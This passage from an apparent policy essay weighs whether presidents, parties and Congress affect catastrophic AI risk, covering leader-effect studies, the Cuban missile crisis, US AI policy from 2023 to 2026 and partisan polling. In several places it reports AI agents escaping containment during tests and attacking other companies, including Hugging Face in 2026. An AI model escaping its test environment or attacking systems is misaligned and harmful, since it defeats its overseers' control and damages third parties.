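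Berry and Fowler then applied the test inside the United States. Governors affected their states' revenue and property crime, but not income or employment. The governor's party explained almost none of this, so the differences were mainly between individuals. Mayors had no detectable effect on any outcome measured, even crime, although they appoint the police chief.

They also tested the chief executives of nearly 600 large American firms and found a clear effect on only one of nine financial measures. The same test found large effects for sports coaches, so it can detect good leadership. The result for chief executives counts slightly against the view that the heads of AI companies matter more than presidents, but the study measured things like cash flow and debt. A chief executive who makes little difference to profits might still decide whether to release a dangerous model.

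### Assassins who missed

In November 1939 a carpenter named Georg Elser hid a bomb in a Munich beer hall where Hitler was due to speak. Hitler left early, 13 minutes before the bomb exploded. Whether an assassin succeeds often depends on this kind of luck, so a country whose leader survived an attempt is a good comparison for one whose leader died.

*Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken, 2009) compares successful and failed assassination attempts on national leaders. It covers 298 attempts from 1875 to 2004, 59 of which killed the leader. A country was 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy after an autocrat was assassinated than after an attempt failed. Killing a democratic leader had no comparable effect on institutions. Small conflicts tended to intensify after successful assassinations, but there was some evidence that major wars ended sooner.

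An assassination differs from an ordinary change of leader because the violence itself may frighten or encourage people. The estimates, especially those for war, are also rough because there were so few deaths. But the main finding matters for the argument about AI and dictatorship because it shows that one person's survival can affect what type of government a country has. This makes it harder to separate evidence about leaders from evidence about types of government.

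### What changes when a different party wins

Close elections provide a similar experiment for parties. If one candidate wins by a few hundred votes, the weather or a traffic jam could have reversed the result, so places where Democrats barely won should otherwise resemble places where Republicans barely won.

*Incremental Democracy* (Caughey, Warshaw and Xu, 2017) used this method to study party control of American states. It combined nearly 150 policies, on subjects from welfare and taxes to abortion and the death penalty, into a single yearly measure of how liberal each state was from 1936 to 2014. It also compared each state with itself over time.

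Individual cases vary too much to show how party control usually affects state policy. Ohio Democrats won full control of their state in 1948 but passed no major liberal policies, and the Democratic governor proposed spending cuts. North Carolina Republicans gained full control in 2012 and quickly cut unemployment insurance, repealed the estate tax and tightened restrictions on abortion.

The average effect is small. Even in recent years, electing a Democratic governor rather than a Republican raises the share of policies on which a state has the liberal option by about half a percentage point. The 2010 data included 45 yes-or-no policies, so this is equivalent to about one in every four or five such elections changing a single policy. The effect is tiny compared with some differences between states. In 2010, Massachusetts had the liberal option on 77% of these policies and Mississippi on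 17%.

Any effect a governor has is complete by the second year. The effect of controlling the lower house of the legislature appears in the first year and is gone by the fourth. One likely reason is that voters turn against the party that won. A party that narrowly wins the governorship typically loses seats at the next legislative election, much as Republicans lost Congress in 2026.

Party control began to matter more as the parties moved apart. Before the 1970s a governor's party had almost no effect on policy, but since about 1980 the effect has been roughly double the average for the whole period studied. The effect is also larger in states where the parties' legislators and voters disagree more. *From Backwaters to Major Policymakers* (2018), which covers 16 policy areas from 1970 to 2014, describes states as having moved to the centre of partisan conflict, with taxes and abortion rights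 differing more from state to state.

Politicians' votes differ far more than the policies that result. David Lee, Enrico Moretti and Matthew Butler compared US House members who had won close elections between 1946 and 1995, and found that the Democrats scored nearly 50 points higher than the Republicans on a 100-point scale of liberal voting. But passing a law takes many people's agreement, so replacing one politician with a very different one may not change policy.

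Policy can also change without a change of party. Political Science Now's *Policy Preferences and Policy Change* summarises research by Caughey and Warshaw showing that state policies follow public opinion over time, and that changes in the governing party explain only a fraction of this response. If AI policy works the same way, a frightened public might eventually get restrictions from either party. But large policy shifts happen gradually, over many years.

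These averages can also obscure an important change to a single policy. A governor who changed one very important policy and left 149 others alone would barely affect the combined measure. For transformative AI, one decision, such as whether to halt a training run, might matter more than everything else a government does.

Party is not always a good guide to what a politician will do. According to research that Caughey and colleagues cite, Democratic governors who could run again raised taxes, while those in their final term cut them. A president who cannot run again may likewise feel less bound by what his voters expect.

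### War and the missile crisis

Decisions to use force resemble decisions in an AI crisis more than decisions about tax policy do, because a few people make them quickly and the results can be irreversible. In *Why Leaders Fight* (2015), Michael Horowitz, Allan Stam and Cali Ellis studied the backgrounds of more than 2,000 leaders who held office between 1875 and 2004. Leaders who had served in the armed forces but never seen combat were among the most likely to start military conflicts, as were former rebels. The researchers suggest that military service makes people more comfortable with force, but that those who see combat also learn how much harm it does.

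This gives some support to judging presidential candidates on character and experience. But it is weaker evidence than the studies of deaths and close elections, because nobody assigned these leaders to their countries at random. A country that expects a war may choose a soldier to lead it. Statistical controls can remove only part of this problem.

The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 is only one case, but it is unusually well documented because President John F. Kennedy secretly recorded many of the meetings. When he learned on 16 October that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, he leaned towards an air strike, but over the next few days he came to prefer a naval blockade. The heads of the armed forces still wanted to attack, and on 19 October General Curtis LeMay told Kennedy that a blockade was almost as bad as the appeasement of Hitler at Munich.

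On 27 October 1962, a Soviet missile shot down an American spy plane over Cuba and killed its pilot. The military chiefs recommended a large air strike followed by an invasion. Kennedy refused to order immediate retaliation. Most of his civilian advisers disliked the idea of trading American missiles in Turkey for the Soviet ones in Cuba, but he sent his brother Robert to promise the Soviet ambassador privately that the missiles in Turkey would be removed. The next day the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that he would withdraw the missiles from Cuba.

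During the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans did not know that Soviet troops in Cuba already had nuclear warheads for short-range weapons and might have used them against an invasion. A president who followed his generals' advice to invade could easily have started a nuclear war without intending to.

The Cuban missile crisis is much better evidence that a president's choices can matter enormously than that electing Kennedy made the world safer. Nobody knows what Richard Nixon, who narrowly lost to Kennedy in 1960, would have done. Kennedy had also helped bring the crisis about by backing a failed invasion of Cuba by exiles in 1961, which gave Khrushchev a reason to defend the island. Kennedy may therefore have both raised the chance of a crisis and lowered the chance that it would end in disaster.

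Time also mattered, because Kennedy was at first inclined to bomb the missile sites and had most of a week to change his mind before he announced the blockade. If an AI crisis gives a president only hours to decide, the president's first instincts and the advisers already present will matter more.

### Democracy, famine and disasters

The best-known argument that democracies handle danger better comes from the economist Amartya Sen. He observed that famines have not occurred in functioning democracies with a free press, even poor ones. Newspapers report that people are starving, opposition politicians demand action, and a government that wants to win the next election sends food. A famine killed two to three million people in Bengal in 1943, under British rule, and India has had none on that scale since independence. In China, tens of millions starved around 1960. Local officials had exaggerated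 the harvests to please their superiors, and no independent newspaper could contradict them.

Critics think Sen's claim is too strong. In a 2009 article, Olivier Rubin examined food crises under elected governments in the Indian state of Bihar in 1966–67, in Malawi in 2002 and in Niger in 2005. Whether these cases refute Sen depends on how many deaths make a famine and how well a democracy must function to qualify. If every failure to prevent famine counts as proof that a country wasn't a functioning democracy, the claim is true by definition and has little content.

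Sen pointed out a more serious limit. He and Jean Drèze calculated in 1989 that ordinary hunger and disease kept India's death rate so far above China's that the extra deaths every eight years outnumbered those from China's great famine. India's democratic governments responded to a sudden, visible disaster but tolerated a slow one that got less attention.

Matthew Kahn's *The Death Toll from Natural Disasters* (2005) covers 73 countries from 1980 to 2002. Rich countries had about as many disasters as poor ones, but fewer people died in them. Democracies also suffered fewer deaths. This is a correlation, though, and democracies tend to differ from autocracies in many other ways that save lives, including how well they enforce building rules.

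Thomas Bollyky and colleagues (2022) compared Covid-19 in 177 countries and found fewer infections where people trusted their government and one another. If the link was causal, raising trust between people everywhere to at least the Danish level would have prevented about 40% of infections. A democracy whose citizens distrust each other may therefore handle a pandemic worse than we would expect from its constitution.

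Sen's explanation applies only in part to AI. An elected government facing famine can see the danger, knows that the remedy is food, and answers to voters who are among the victims. Small AI accidents might put similar pressure on governments. But loss of control of AI might come without visible warning, and there is no agreed remedy for it yet.

The Bengal famine also raises a problem for people who want democracies to lead in AI. Britain was a democracy in 1943, but the people starving in Bengal could not vote its government out. A country that controlled the most powerful AI would affect billions of people who cannot vote in its elections, and the pressure Sen describes would protect them much less.

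### From averages to a single event

Most of these studies measure average effects on common outcomes, while the claim about AI concerns one event that has never happened. Jones and Olken had a milder version of this problem when they studied war. They found no unusual changes in conflict after leaders died, but warned that wars may be too rare for 57 deaths to reveal an effect.

Differences in catastrophic risk are much harder to detect. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 1% per term under one kind of leader and 2% under another. A standard statistical test would need about 2,300 terms under each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Jones and Olken's whole dataset contains 1,294 periods in office, from 130 countries. No historical study could reliably detect an effect of this size, even though doubling the risk of catastrophe would be a very good reason to vote against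 someone.

A small average effect can also hide a large effect in the terms that matter. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the choice of leader makes no difference to the chance of disaster in 19 terms out of 20. In the other term there is a crisis, and a better leader lowers the chance from 50% to 30%. The average effect is one percentage point, but anyone who knew that the next term would contain the crisis should use 20 points.

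However, someone could make the same argument about any danger that has never occurred. The evidence doesn't rule out a large effect in a crisis, but it doesn't establish one either. It is better to ask which past decisions most resemble the ones that AI would require.

Jones and Olken found that leaders matter most where nobody can check them, which supports a larger effect of who governs on AI risk. A president who can cut off a company's model in an afternoon is, for that decision, closer to an autocrat without a legislature than to a governor negotiating a budget. The Cuban missile crisis also supports a larger effect, because the president had to decide before Congress, the courts or the voters could do much to check him.

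If safety depends on passing laws, any one election should have a fairly small effect on AI risk, because the better comparison is with US states, where a change of party moves policy slightly and the opposition soon recovers. Operation Warp Speed suggests that even a large new programme can depend more on a few appointees than on the party in power.

The opposition's recovery reduces the effect only if the next government can undo the damage. A state can restore unemployment benefits after an election, but some of the losses on Peter Barnett's list, such as the release of a dangerous model, are nearly permanent.

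## How US AI policy has changed with changes of government

The presidency has changed party once since frontier AI became a political issue, when Trump succeeded Biden in January 2025. Trump cancelled Biden's main AI policy within hours but kept other parts of Biden's approach. In 2026, without any election in between, he adopted some measures similar to those he had cancelled.

### The 2023 order

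Biden's AI policy was easy to undo because hardly any of it was law. Brookings counted 298 AI-related bills introduced between 2017 and mid-2024, but Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law. Biden therefore relied on the executive branch. In July 2023, leading developers gave him voluntary commitments on safety and security. His executive order that October required developers to report safety tests for models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, but no model on the market was yet that large. The Commerce Department proposed a rule for regular quarterly reports in September 2024 but had not finished it when Biden left office.

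Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. A guest on Lawfare's podcast described a "sea change" under the new administration, from overseeing the safety of frontier models to accelerating and deregulating AI. In February, Vance told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the future of AI by hand-wringing about safety.

This AI policy changed more plainly with the government than any other, but the change may not have affected the risk of catastrophe much. One advocate who had lobbied Congress for AI safety laws thought the order would have reduced that risk only slightly, because a company could have reported that its model seemed dangerous and then released it anyway. Preventing the release would have required further rules, and the advocate thought that acting without Congress had made those harder to pass. Someone else replied that a company has a strong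 incentive to fix problems it must report, and that the order had made it more acceptable to talk about regulating training as well as release.

The advocate seems right about the order's direct effect, but its indirect effect is harder to dismiss. Officials who had read three years of test reports might have been better prepared for the incidents of 2026.

The order also addressed misuse by using federal research funding to encourage suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen their orders for dangerous sequences. Trump kept the idea, calling for a revised screening policy in May 2025 and supporting screening in his AI Action Plan two months later.

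In June 2026 Trump also returned to testing. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported that he had signed an order for the government to evaluate frontier models and get early access to them, if the developers agreed. Biden's requirements for companies were public, but the nonprofit Protect Democracy has had to sue for a copy of Trump's framework, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Officials had also reportedly discussed taking shares in the major AI companies, which would mean the government profited from the products it was supposed to check.

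### Testing and chips

The government's AI testing body has survived the change of party but been renamed twice. Biden's Commerce Department announced it as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. After Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) predicts that Congress will ask how the centre's mission has changed and whether recent changes in its staff and leadership have weakened it. The new names don't affect catastrophic risk, but losing expert staff could, because few other people in government can test a frontier model.

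Administrations of both parties have restricted technology exports to China. Trump's first administration restricted sales to the Chinese company Huawei in 2019 and kept advanced chip-making equipment from SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, in 2020. Biden went much further from October 2022 by restricting AI chips as well. In his last days in office he issued a rule that would have limited chip exports to most of the world, but Trump's second administration withdrew it in May 2025.

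Trump then loosened the kind of export controls his first administration had helped to create. His officials blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 but agreed to allow them in July. In December he announced that Nvidia could sell China the more powerful H200 if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. According to WilmerHale, Democrats in Congress are investigating the approvals, amid reports that the Commerce Department paused an inquiry into suspected smuggling.

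Chip policy probably affects catastrophic risk more than the 2023 order did, because it influences both the American lead and the chance of an agreement with Beijing. But people who fear different catastrophes can reasonably disagree about which policy is safer.

### Attempts to override state laws

Biden's administration made no serious attempt to stop states regulating AI. Under Trump, House Republicans put a ten-year ban on most state AI rules into a 2025 budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal money from states that kept them. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) points out that he acted on his own although his party's elected leaders had almost unanimously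 rejected the idea of blocking state rules. Leicht's *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* calls the order a victory for the coalition that wants faster development, and notes that it was controversial even among Republicans.

An executive order cannot repeal state laws, so in March 2026 the White House gave Congress a framework for federal legislation that would override many state AI laws. Biometric Update's *AI regulation set to become US midterm battleground* describes the dispute since then as being over whether a federal law should set minimum requirements that states can add to, or bar states from going further. Congress has had the same dispute over privacy for years and has not passed a national privacy law.

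California and New York have the main binding safety laws for frontier developers in the United States. A federal law that set weak standards and barred states from exceeding them would remove duties to plan for catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. One with strong standards might be an improvement, since it would protect people in every state. The attempt to override state laws clearly came with the change of government, but Congress has so far prevented most of the effect it could have had on risk.

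### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories included Musk, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. According to Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026), each company is to monitor the capabilities and alignment of its frontier models during training and deployment, with safeguards against cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and unauthorised access to technical systems. Each should also hire outside assessors, whose reports go to an independent committee of the company's board.

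The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". It is similar in form to the commitments that Biden obtained in 2023. Unlike the June directive against Fable 5, it also covers models that are still in training. But each company chooses its own auditor, which reports to the company's board, and a company that breaks its promise faces no legal penalty. Companies might comply out of fear of a president who has already forced one of them to withdraw a model.

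Trump created the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the group, which reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Associated Press, 2026). Its members include the head of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. By mid-October the Force had told developers to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that it had also started a 120-day clock. That period would end in February 2027.

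The Force met six of the companies on 3 December to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the White House's account:

- By 31 December, each company should have an internal team and an outside auditor to monitor safety. It should also announce how it will keep models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways".
- By 31 January, it should have minimum standards for its internal controls, and the board committee should have met to review compliance.

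These dates will at least make it easier to see whether the companies have done anything. Biden had no task force quite like this one, but the change came more from events than from which party was in power. Trump signed the accord after 20 months in office, and after AI agents had broken out of tests and attacked other companies.

### Talks with China

Biden's officials held talks on AI risk with Chinese counterparts in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Brookings expected little of this to survive under Trump. It found it hard to imagine official talks continuing without interruption, and even harder to imagine agreement on shared rules for advanced AI.

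In September 2026, Trump and Xi discussed AI and agreed that safety measures were necessary, the Czech news site iDNES.cz (2026) reported. The United States then announced a regular dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Such a channel could lower the risk of war if, for example, one country mistook a runaway AI agent for an attack by the other. The talks will do less to reduce the risk of losing control of AI unless they lead to limits that each side can verify. iDNES.cz also reports that Trump does not share the fear of AI escaping control and says nobody can hold back its development.

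### Disagreement inside the parties

Gavin Newsom, California's Democratic governor, vetoed state senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 in September 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. Exactly a year later he signed Wiener's SB 53, which Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* called the senator's "big comeback". SB 53 makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. SB 1047 would also have required them to be able to shut a model down, and would have let the state sue over severe harm. Newsom also signed a law on companion chatbots in October 2025.

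The same party governed California throughout, so party cannot explain the different results. The second time, Newsom had a weaker bill, a report from experts he had appointed after the veto, and another year of AI progress to consider.

Republicans in Congress disagree even more. In September 2025, Senator Ted Cruz proposed letting AI companies apply for two-year waivers from federal rules, which by default could be extended to ten years, according to Transformer's *What Ted Cruz’s SANDBOX Act would actually do*. That same month, his Republican colleague Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to make developers submit advanced systems to government tests before release. Two other Republican senators, John Kennedy and Marsha Blackburn, have also pushed for action on AI. In the House, Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the Energy and Commerce Committee, said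 he supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue", according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, find at least four camps among Democrats, and one party insider told them, "There is no plan." Progressives want moratoriums and protection for workers. Business-friendly members prefer to pace AI development rather than ban it. A third group would start with disclosure rules that some states already have, and a fourth wants independent audits of frontier models and limits on chip exports. The most drastic proposal is a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, and Representative Greg Casar. It would ban the development of superintelligence, with penalties comparable to those for illegally developing nuclear weapons, according to Tom's Hardware's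 *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*.

A voter who knows only that a candidate is a Republican therefore can't tell whether the candidate would side with Cruz or Hawley. This would matter less for votes in Congress if party leaders enforced a common position, but neither party has had one on frontier AI.

### What the 2024 predictions got right

Two years later it is possible to check some of what people predicted during the 2024 campaign, including the volunteers for Harris and Hammond.

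| Prediction | Made by | What happened by December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump would cancel Biden's order on his first day | Volunteers, Brookings | He did | Right |
| Musk would fall out of favour with Trump | Volunteers | They fell out publicly in June 2025, but Musk signed the accord beside him in 2026 | Right for a time |
| Limits on chip exports would continue or become tighter | Brookings | They continued, but Trump loosened them for some powerful chips | Half wrong |
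| Trump might favour voluntary commitments from companies | Brookings | He signed the accord | Right |
| Trump would care about extreme harms but less about civil rights | Brookings | The accord covers cyber, biological and chemical threats | Mostly right |
| Official talks with China were unlikely to continue without a break | Brookings | Trump and Xi agreed to a new dialogue | Too pessimistic about talks |
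| Republicans could act on AGI risk before it became obvious | Hammond | The strongest federal measures came after alarming capabilities or incidents | Wrong so far |
| Democrats would turn AI policy towards bias and discrimination | Hammond | Leading proposals concern audits, incidents and liability, as well as jobs and data centres | Mostly wrong so far |
| Republican dislike of big technology companies could cause a backlash | Hammond | Several senior Republicans support binding rules | Partly right |
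| China would be more likely to invade Taiwan under Trump | Volunteers | It has not invaded | Cannot be judged |
| An AI catastrophe before 2032 would be more likely under Trump | Volunteers | None has happened | Cannot be judged |

The first prediction was easy, because Trump had promised to cancel the order. The prediction about Democrats isn't a completely fair test, because a party in opposition doesn't have to satisfy its member groups the way a governing party does.

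Hammond's claim that a party led by ideas would act early matters more, because it was his main reason for trusting Republicans with AI. In 2025 the administration mostly removed safety measures. It began to restrict and test frontier models in 2026, after seeing what they could do. This fits Dean Ball's description of a reactive government better than Hammond's example of Operation Warp Speed.

Warp Speed turned out to be a poor guide to Trump's second term. Hammond hoped it would lead to more mRNA vaccines, for diseases such as malaria and influenza. The volunteers worried that Trump would give a senior job to Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a prominent opponent of vaccines. Trump made him health secretary, and in August 2025 Kennedy's department cancelled about $500 million of mRNA vaccine projects. Fast vaccines are one of the better defences against an engineered pandemic, so this appointment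 may have affected catastrophic risk more than the repeal of Biden's order did.

### What Harris would have done

Harris would almost certainly have kept the 2023 order, and she would not have made Kennedy health secretary. It is much harder to say whether the chance of catastrophe would have been lower under her, because nobody can observe what would have happened if she had been president.

Harris would probably have faced a Republican Senate, and without new laws she could have used only existing executive powers. Courts might have struck down the reporting rule. Even if it had survived, it might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, because OpenAI's agents escaped during a test and the rule was about reporting test results. But officials might have learned of earlier warning signs and demanded better containment. Harris might also have kept tighter limits on chips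 but failed to get a dialogue with Xi. These guesses are all reasonable, and they do not all favour the same candidate.

Comparing Biden's years with Trump's does not isolate the president's effect on policy, because the technology changed too. No AI system in 2023 could have carried out the Hugging Face attack. Trump's own policy also changed a great deal between early 2025 and late 2026. If events could change one president's policy that much, they probably explain part of the difference between Biden's policy and Trump's.

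The absence of a catastrophe tells us almost nothing either. Suppose, for illustration, that a careful government has a 1% chance of catastrophe in its first two years and a careless one has a 3% chance. Someone who began undecided about which kind was in office, and then saw two years pass safely, should be

0.99 / (0.99 + 0.97) ≈ 50.5%

confident that the government is the careful kind. A president can run three times the necessary risk and still look perfectly safe.

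### The new Congress

AI was one issue among many in the 2026 midterm campaign, and it is unclear how strongly it affected the results, according to *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). But the new Democratic majorities have plans for AI. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants enforceable federal standards, independent audits of models before release and mandatory incident reporting, according to National Law Review. Representative Lori Trahan has drafted a bill that would let people sue developers when an AI causes harm by doing something that would be illegal for a person. House Democrats have already asked five frontier developers to tell Congress about safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them.

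The day after the election, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that he suspected a strong law on frontier AI would pass in the first few months of 2027, with tough safety standards and mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models. It would go further than the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan sponsors with the Republican Jay Obernolte, and would override fewer state laws.

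The Democrats need only four Republican senators to end a filibuster. Hashim thinks they can find them, because the defeat will make Republicans bolder about defying Trump. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, agrees that 60 votes are probably within reach. There is some evidence for this. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that the Senate voted 73 to 25 on 9 November to advance a bill on energy permits and data centres' electricity costs. That many votes would also be enough to override a veto in the Senate. But senators of both parties can agree much more easily on electricity costs than on which models a company may release.

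The hardest part of the prediction to believe is that Trump would sign a law. Hashim argues that Trump hates losing and may replace the advisers who led him to this defeat, and that AI companies will soften their opposition as they prepare for a possible Democratic president. National Law Review is more cautious, noting that the administration has opposed binding safety mandates and that vetoes, filibusters and Democratic disagreements may keep many proposals from becoming law before the 2028 election. The 3 December meeting offers little support for Hashim's prediction, since the administration was still working on voluntary promises. If the companies meet their January deadlines, Trump could argue that a law is unnecessary.

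Wiblin expects that only another event at least as shocking as the Hugging Face attack would change Trump's mind or produce the two-thirds majorities needed to override his veto. In the meantime, he thinks Congress could pass popular measures that might win 70 or more votes in the Senate, such as better protection against model theft, stricter chip controls and perhaps kill switches. It could also add funding for CAISSI to a bill that the president would find hard to veto, such as the annual defence bill. Senators could reject nominees whose views on AI they consider dangerous, and committees could make company staff testify under oath. Wiblin doubts that these steps would be enough, because none of them would slow the race between companies.

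Some of it could still reduce risk. Theft of a frontier model would let another government or a criminal group use it without its developer's safeguards, and sworn testimony might reveal failed safety tests that a company had not disclosed. The outgoing Congress could also act before its term ends on 3 January. Crowell & Moring thinks it may restrict chip exports, and some Democrats feared before the election that Republicans would use the last weeks to push through their own AI bill.

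If a strong law passes early in 2027, that will be good evidence that control of Congress can change AI policy even under a president who at first opposed such laws. It would not be conclusive, because the cyberattacks had already made members of both parties more willing to act. A veto would be stronger evidence that the presidency matters. If both chambers passed a strong bill and Trump blocked it, the technology, the companies and the public mood would be the same as if he had signed it, so the country would lack the law because of who was president.

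## Whether campaigning on AI risk makes it a partisan issue

Campaigning is public, unlike voting, so people who worry about AI could become known as allies of one party. The other party might then start to oppose whatever they propose. If that happened, safety measures would pass only when the allied party was in power, and the next government might repeal them.

A partisan cause might still do better than a nonpartisan one, even if it loses half the time, as people who make this objection often say. Suppose a strong law has a 60% chance of passing when a friendly party governs and no chance otherwise, and that party governs half the time. The law's overall chance is then 30%, so keeping the cause out of party politics is better only if it would give the law more than a 30% chance.

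In the United States, though, 60% is probably too generous. To pass a law alone, a party usually needs the presidency, the House and 60 senators, and Democrats last had all three for a few months in 2009 and 2010. A law is also worth much less if the next government repeals it before the danger arrives.

### How an issue acquires a party

In an experiment published in 2003, the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen asked liberal and conservative students to judge a welfare plan. Some read about a plan more generous than any real American programme, and others read about an unusually harsh one. Without party labels, liberals preferred the generous plan and conservatives the harsh one. When Cohen told them which party supported the plan, they followed their own party almost regardless of the plan's content. They also believed the content had persuaded them.

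Most people know little about welfare rules and even less about AI training runs, so it is fairly sensible of them to rely on politicians they trust. But in 2011 the political scientist John Bullock found that when people learned a good deal about a policy, its content affected their opinions at least as much as their party's position did. There is a little similar evidence on AI. In a poll by Verasight (2026), 48% of Republicans supported a proposal for a transfer of AI companies' stock even when the question tied it to Bernie Sanders.

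Climate change is the example that worries people most. In the late 1990s, about the same share of Republicans and Democrats told Gallup that the effects of global warming had begun. By 2008, the share was more than 30 percentage points higher among Democrats. Democrats passed a large climate law in 2022 without any Republican votes, and Republicans repealed much of it in 2025.

Researchers disagree about why this happened, and each explanation suggests something different about AI:

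- Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula argue that Republicans turned against climate science partly because the news so often showed them Democrats, such as Al Gore, talking about it. If so, the choice of messenger matters a great deal.
- Riley Dunlap and Aaron McCright emphasise the fossil fuel industry and conservative think tanks, which spent years spreading doubt. In that case an industry with enough to lose may make an issue partisan whatever its opponents do.
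- Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay found in 2014 that 55% of Republicans accepted a scientific forecast of warming when they read about a free-market solution, but only 22% when the solution was regulation. This suggests that the remedy itself can put a party off.

One helpful difference between AI and climate change is that some of the leading AI companies have asked for regulation. But nearly all the proposed remedies involve more government, so avoiding Democratic messengers might not be enough to keep Republicans' support.

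### What voters of each party think

*The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute's June survey of 1,007 likely voters, supports the case that AI is still a bipartisan issue, calling party differences "negligible". The institute ran the survey itself, using volunteers from online panels. It also has an interest in the result, since Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) describes it as favouring a cautious approach to AI.

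Polls by organisations that don't campaign on AI are a useful check. The Pew Research Center runs its own surveys of a randomly recruited panel, and *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports its results by party. *Artificial Intelligence* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) reports two surveys run by the University of Pennsylvania. *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, 2025) describes one by the University of Massachusetts Amherst. The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC ran the September poll in *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026).

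| View | Poll | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Pew, June 2025, in Anderson and Bishop | 51% | 50% |
| The most powerful AI should have a guaranteed off switch | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 88% | 83% |
| AI will threaten the future of humanity | Eichen and colleagues, April 2025 | 60% | 53% |
| A temporary ban on more powerful AI is better than no regulation | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 73% | 56% |
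| The government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 80% | 58% |
| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC, September 2026, in the Los Angeles Times | About 75% | About 50% |

Majorities of both parties want AI under human control. They differ more on speed, a ban and the government's performance. Trump is surely part of the reason they differ on the government's performance. In March 2025, 54% of Republicans but 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. The Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) treats this as a reversal of the earlier pattern, which suggests that people's trust depends on who is in office.

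Even the AI Policy Institute's own results show party gaps too large to call "negligible". Its report gives the widest gap as 11 points, on export controls, but the full figures in *AI Toplines* (2026) show a 17-point gap on the temporary ban. The sample included only about 340 Republicans, so the true gap on the off switch, measured at five points, could easily be zero or more than ten. An off switch also sounds as if it has no drawbacks. When the institute described the drawbacks of government safety testing as well as the benefits, support was 59%.

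The partisan gap has widened on one AI safety question and narrowed on another. In a January 2025 poll the same institute conducted for Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds*, 47% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans preferred a ban to no regulation. Both figures had risen by June 2026, but the Democratic one rose much faster. Support for Congress formally authorising the government's AI testing body went from 63% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans to 67% and 66%. Between those polls, Trump's administration renamed the body but kept it. Differences in wording may explain some of these changes, but a Republican president's approval may also have made testing more acceptable to Republicans. If so, party cues can increase support for safety measures as well as reduce it.

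Pew's series also shows that the party more concerned about AI can change. In 2023, 59% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI. Republican concern then fell to 50%, while Democratic concern rose to 51%. The national figure hardly moved, and *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) puts it at 52% this June, the same as in 2023.

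### Data centres, jobs and catastrophe

Much of the anger about AI in the 2026 campaign concerned data centres, the buildings full of computers that AI runs on. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports that 23% of voters in an NBC News exit poll called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor. *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*, in the Free Press Journal, gives the same total of 56% but says the question also covered AI.

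These voters mostly had local and practical objections. In August a university survey of 1,000 adults asked why people opposed data centres. According to The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% their bills. Only 13% expressed broad distrust of AI or its industry. Building a data centre in another state would satisfy someone who wants a quieter neighbourhood, but it would do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

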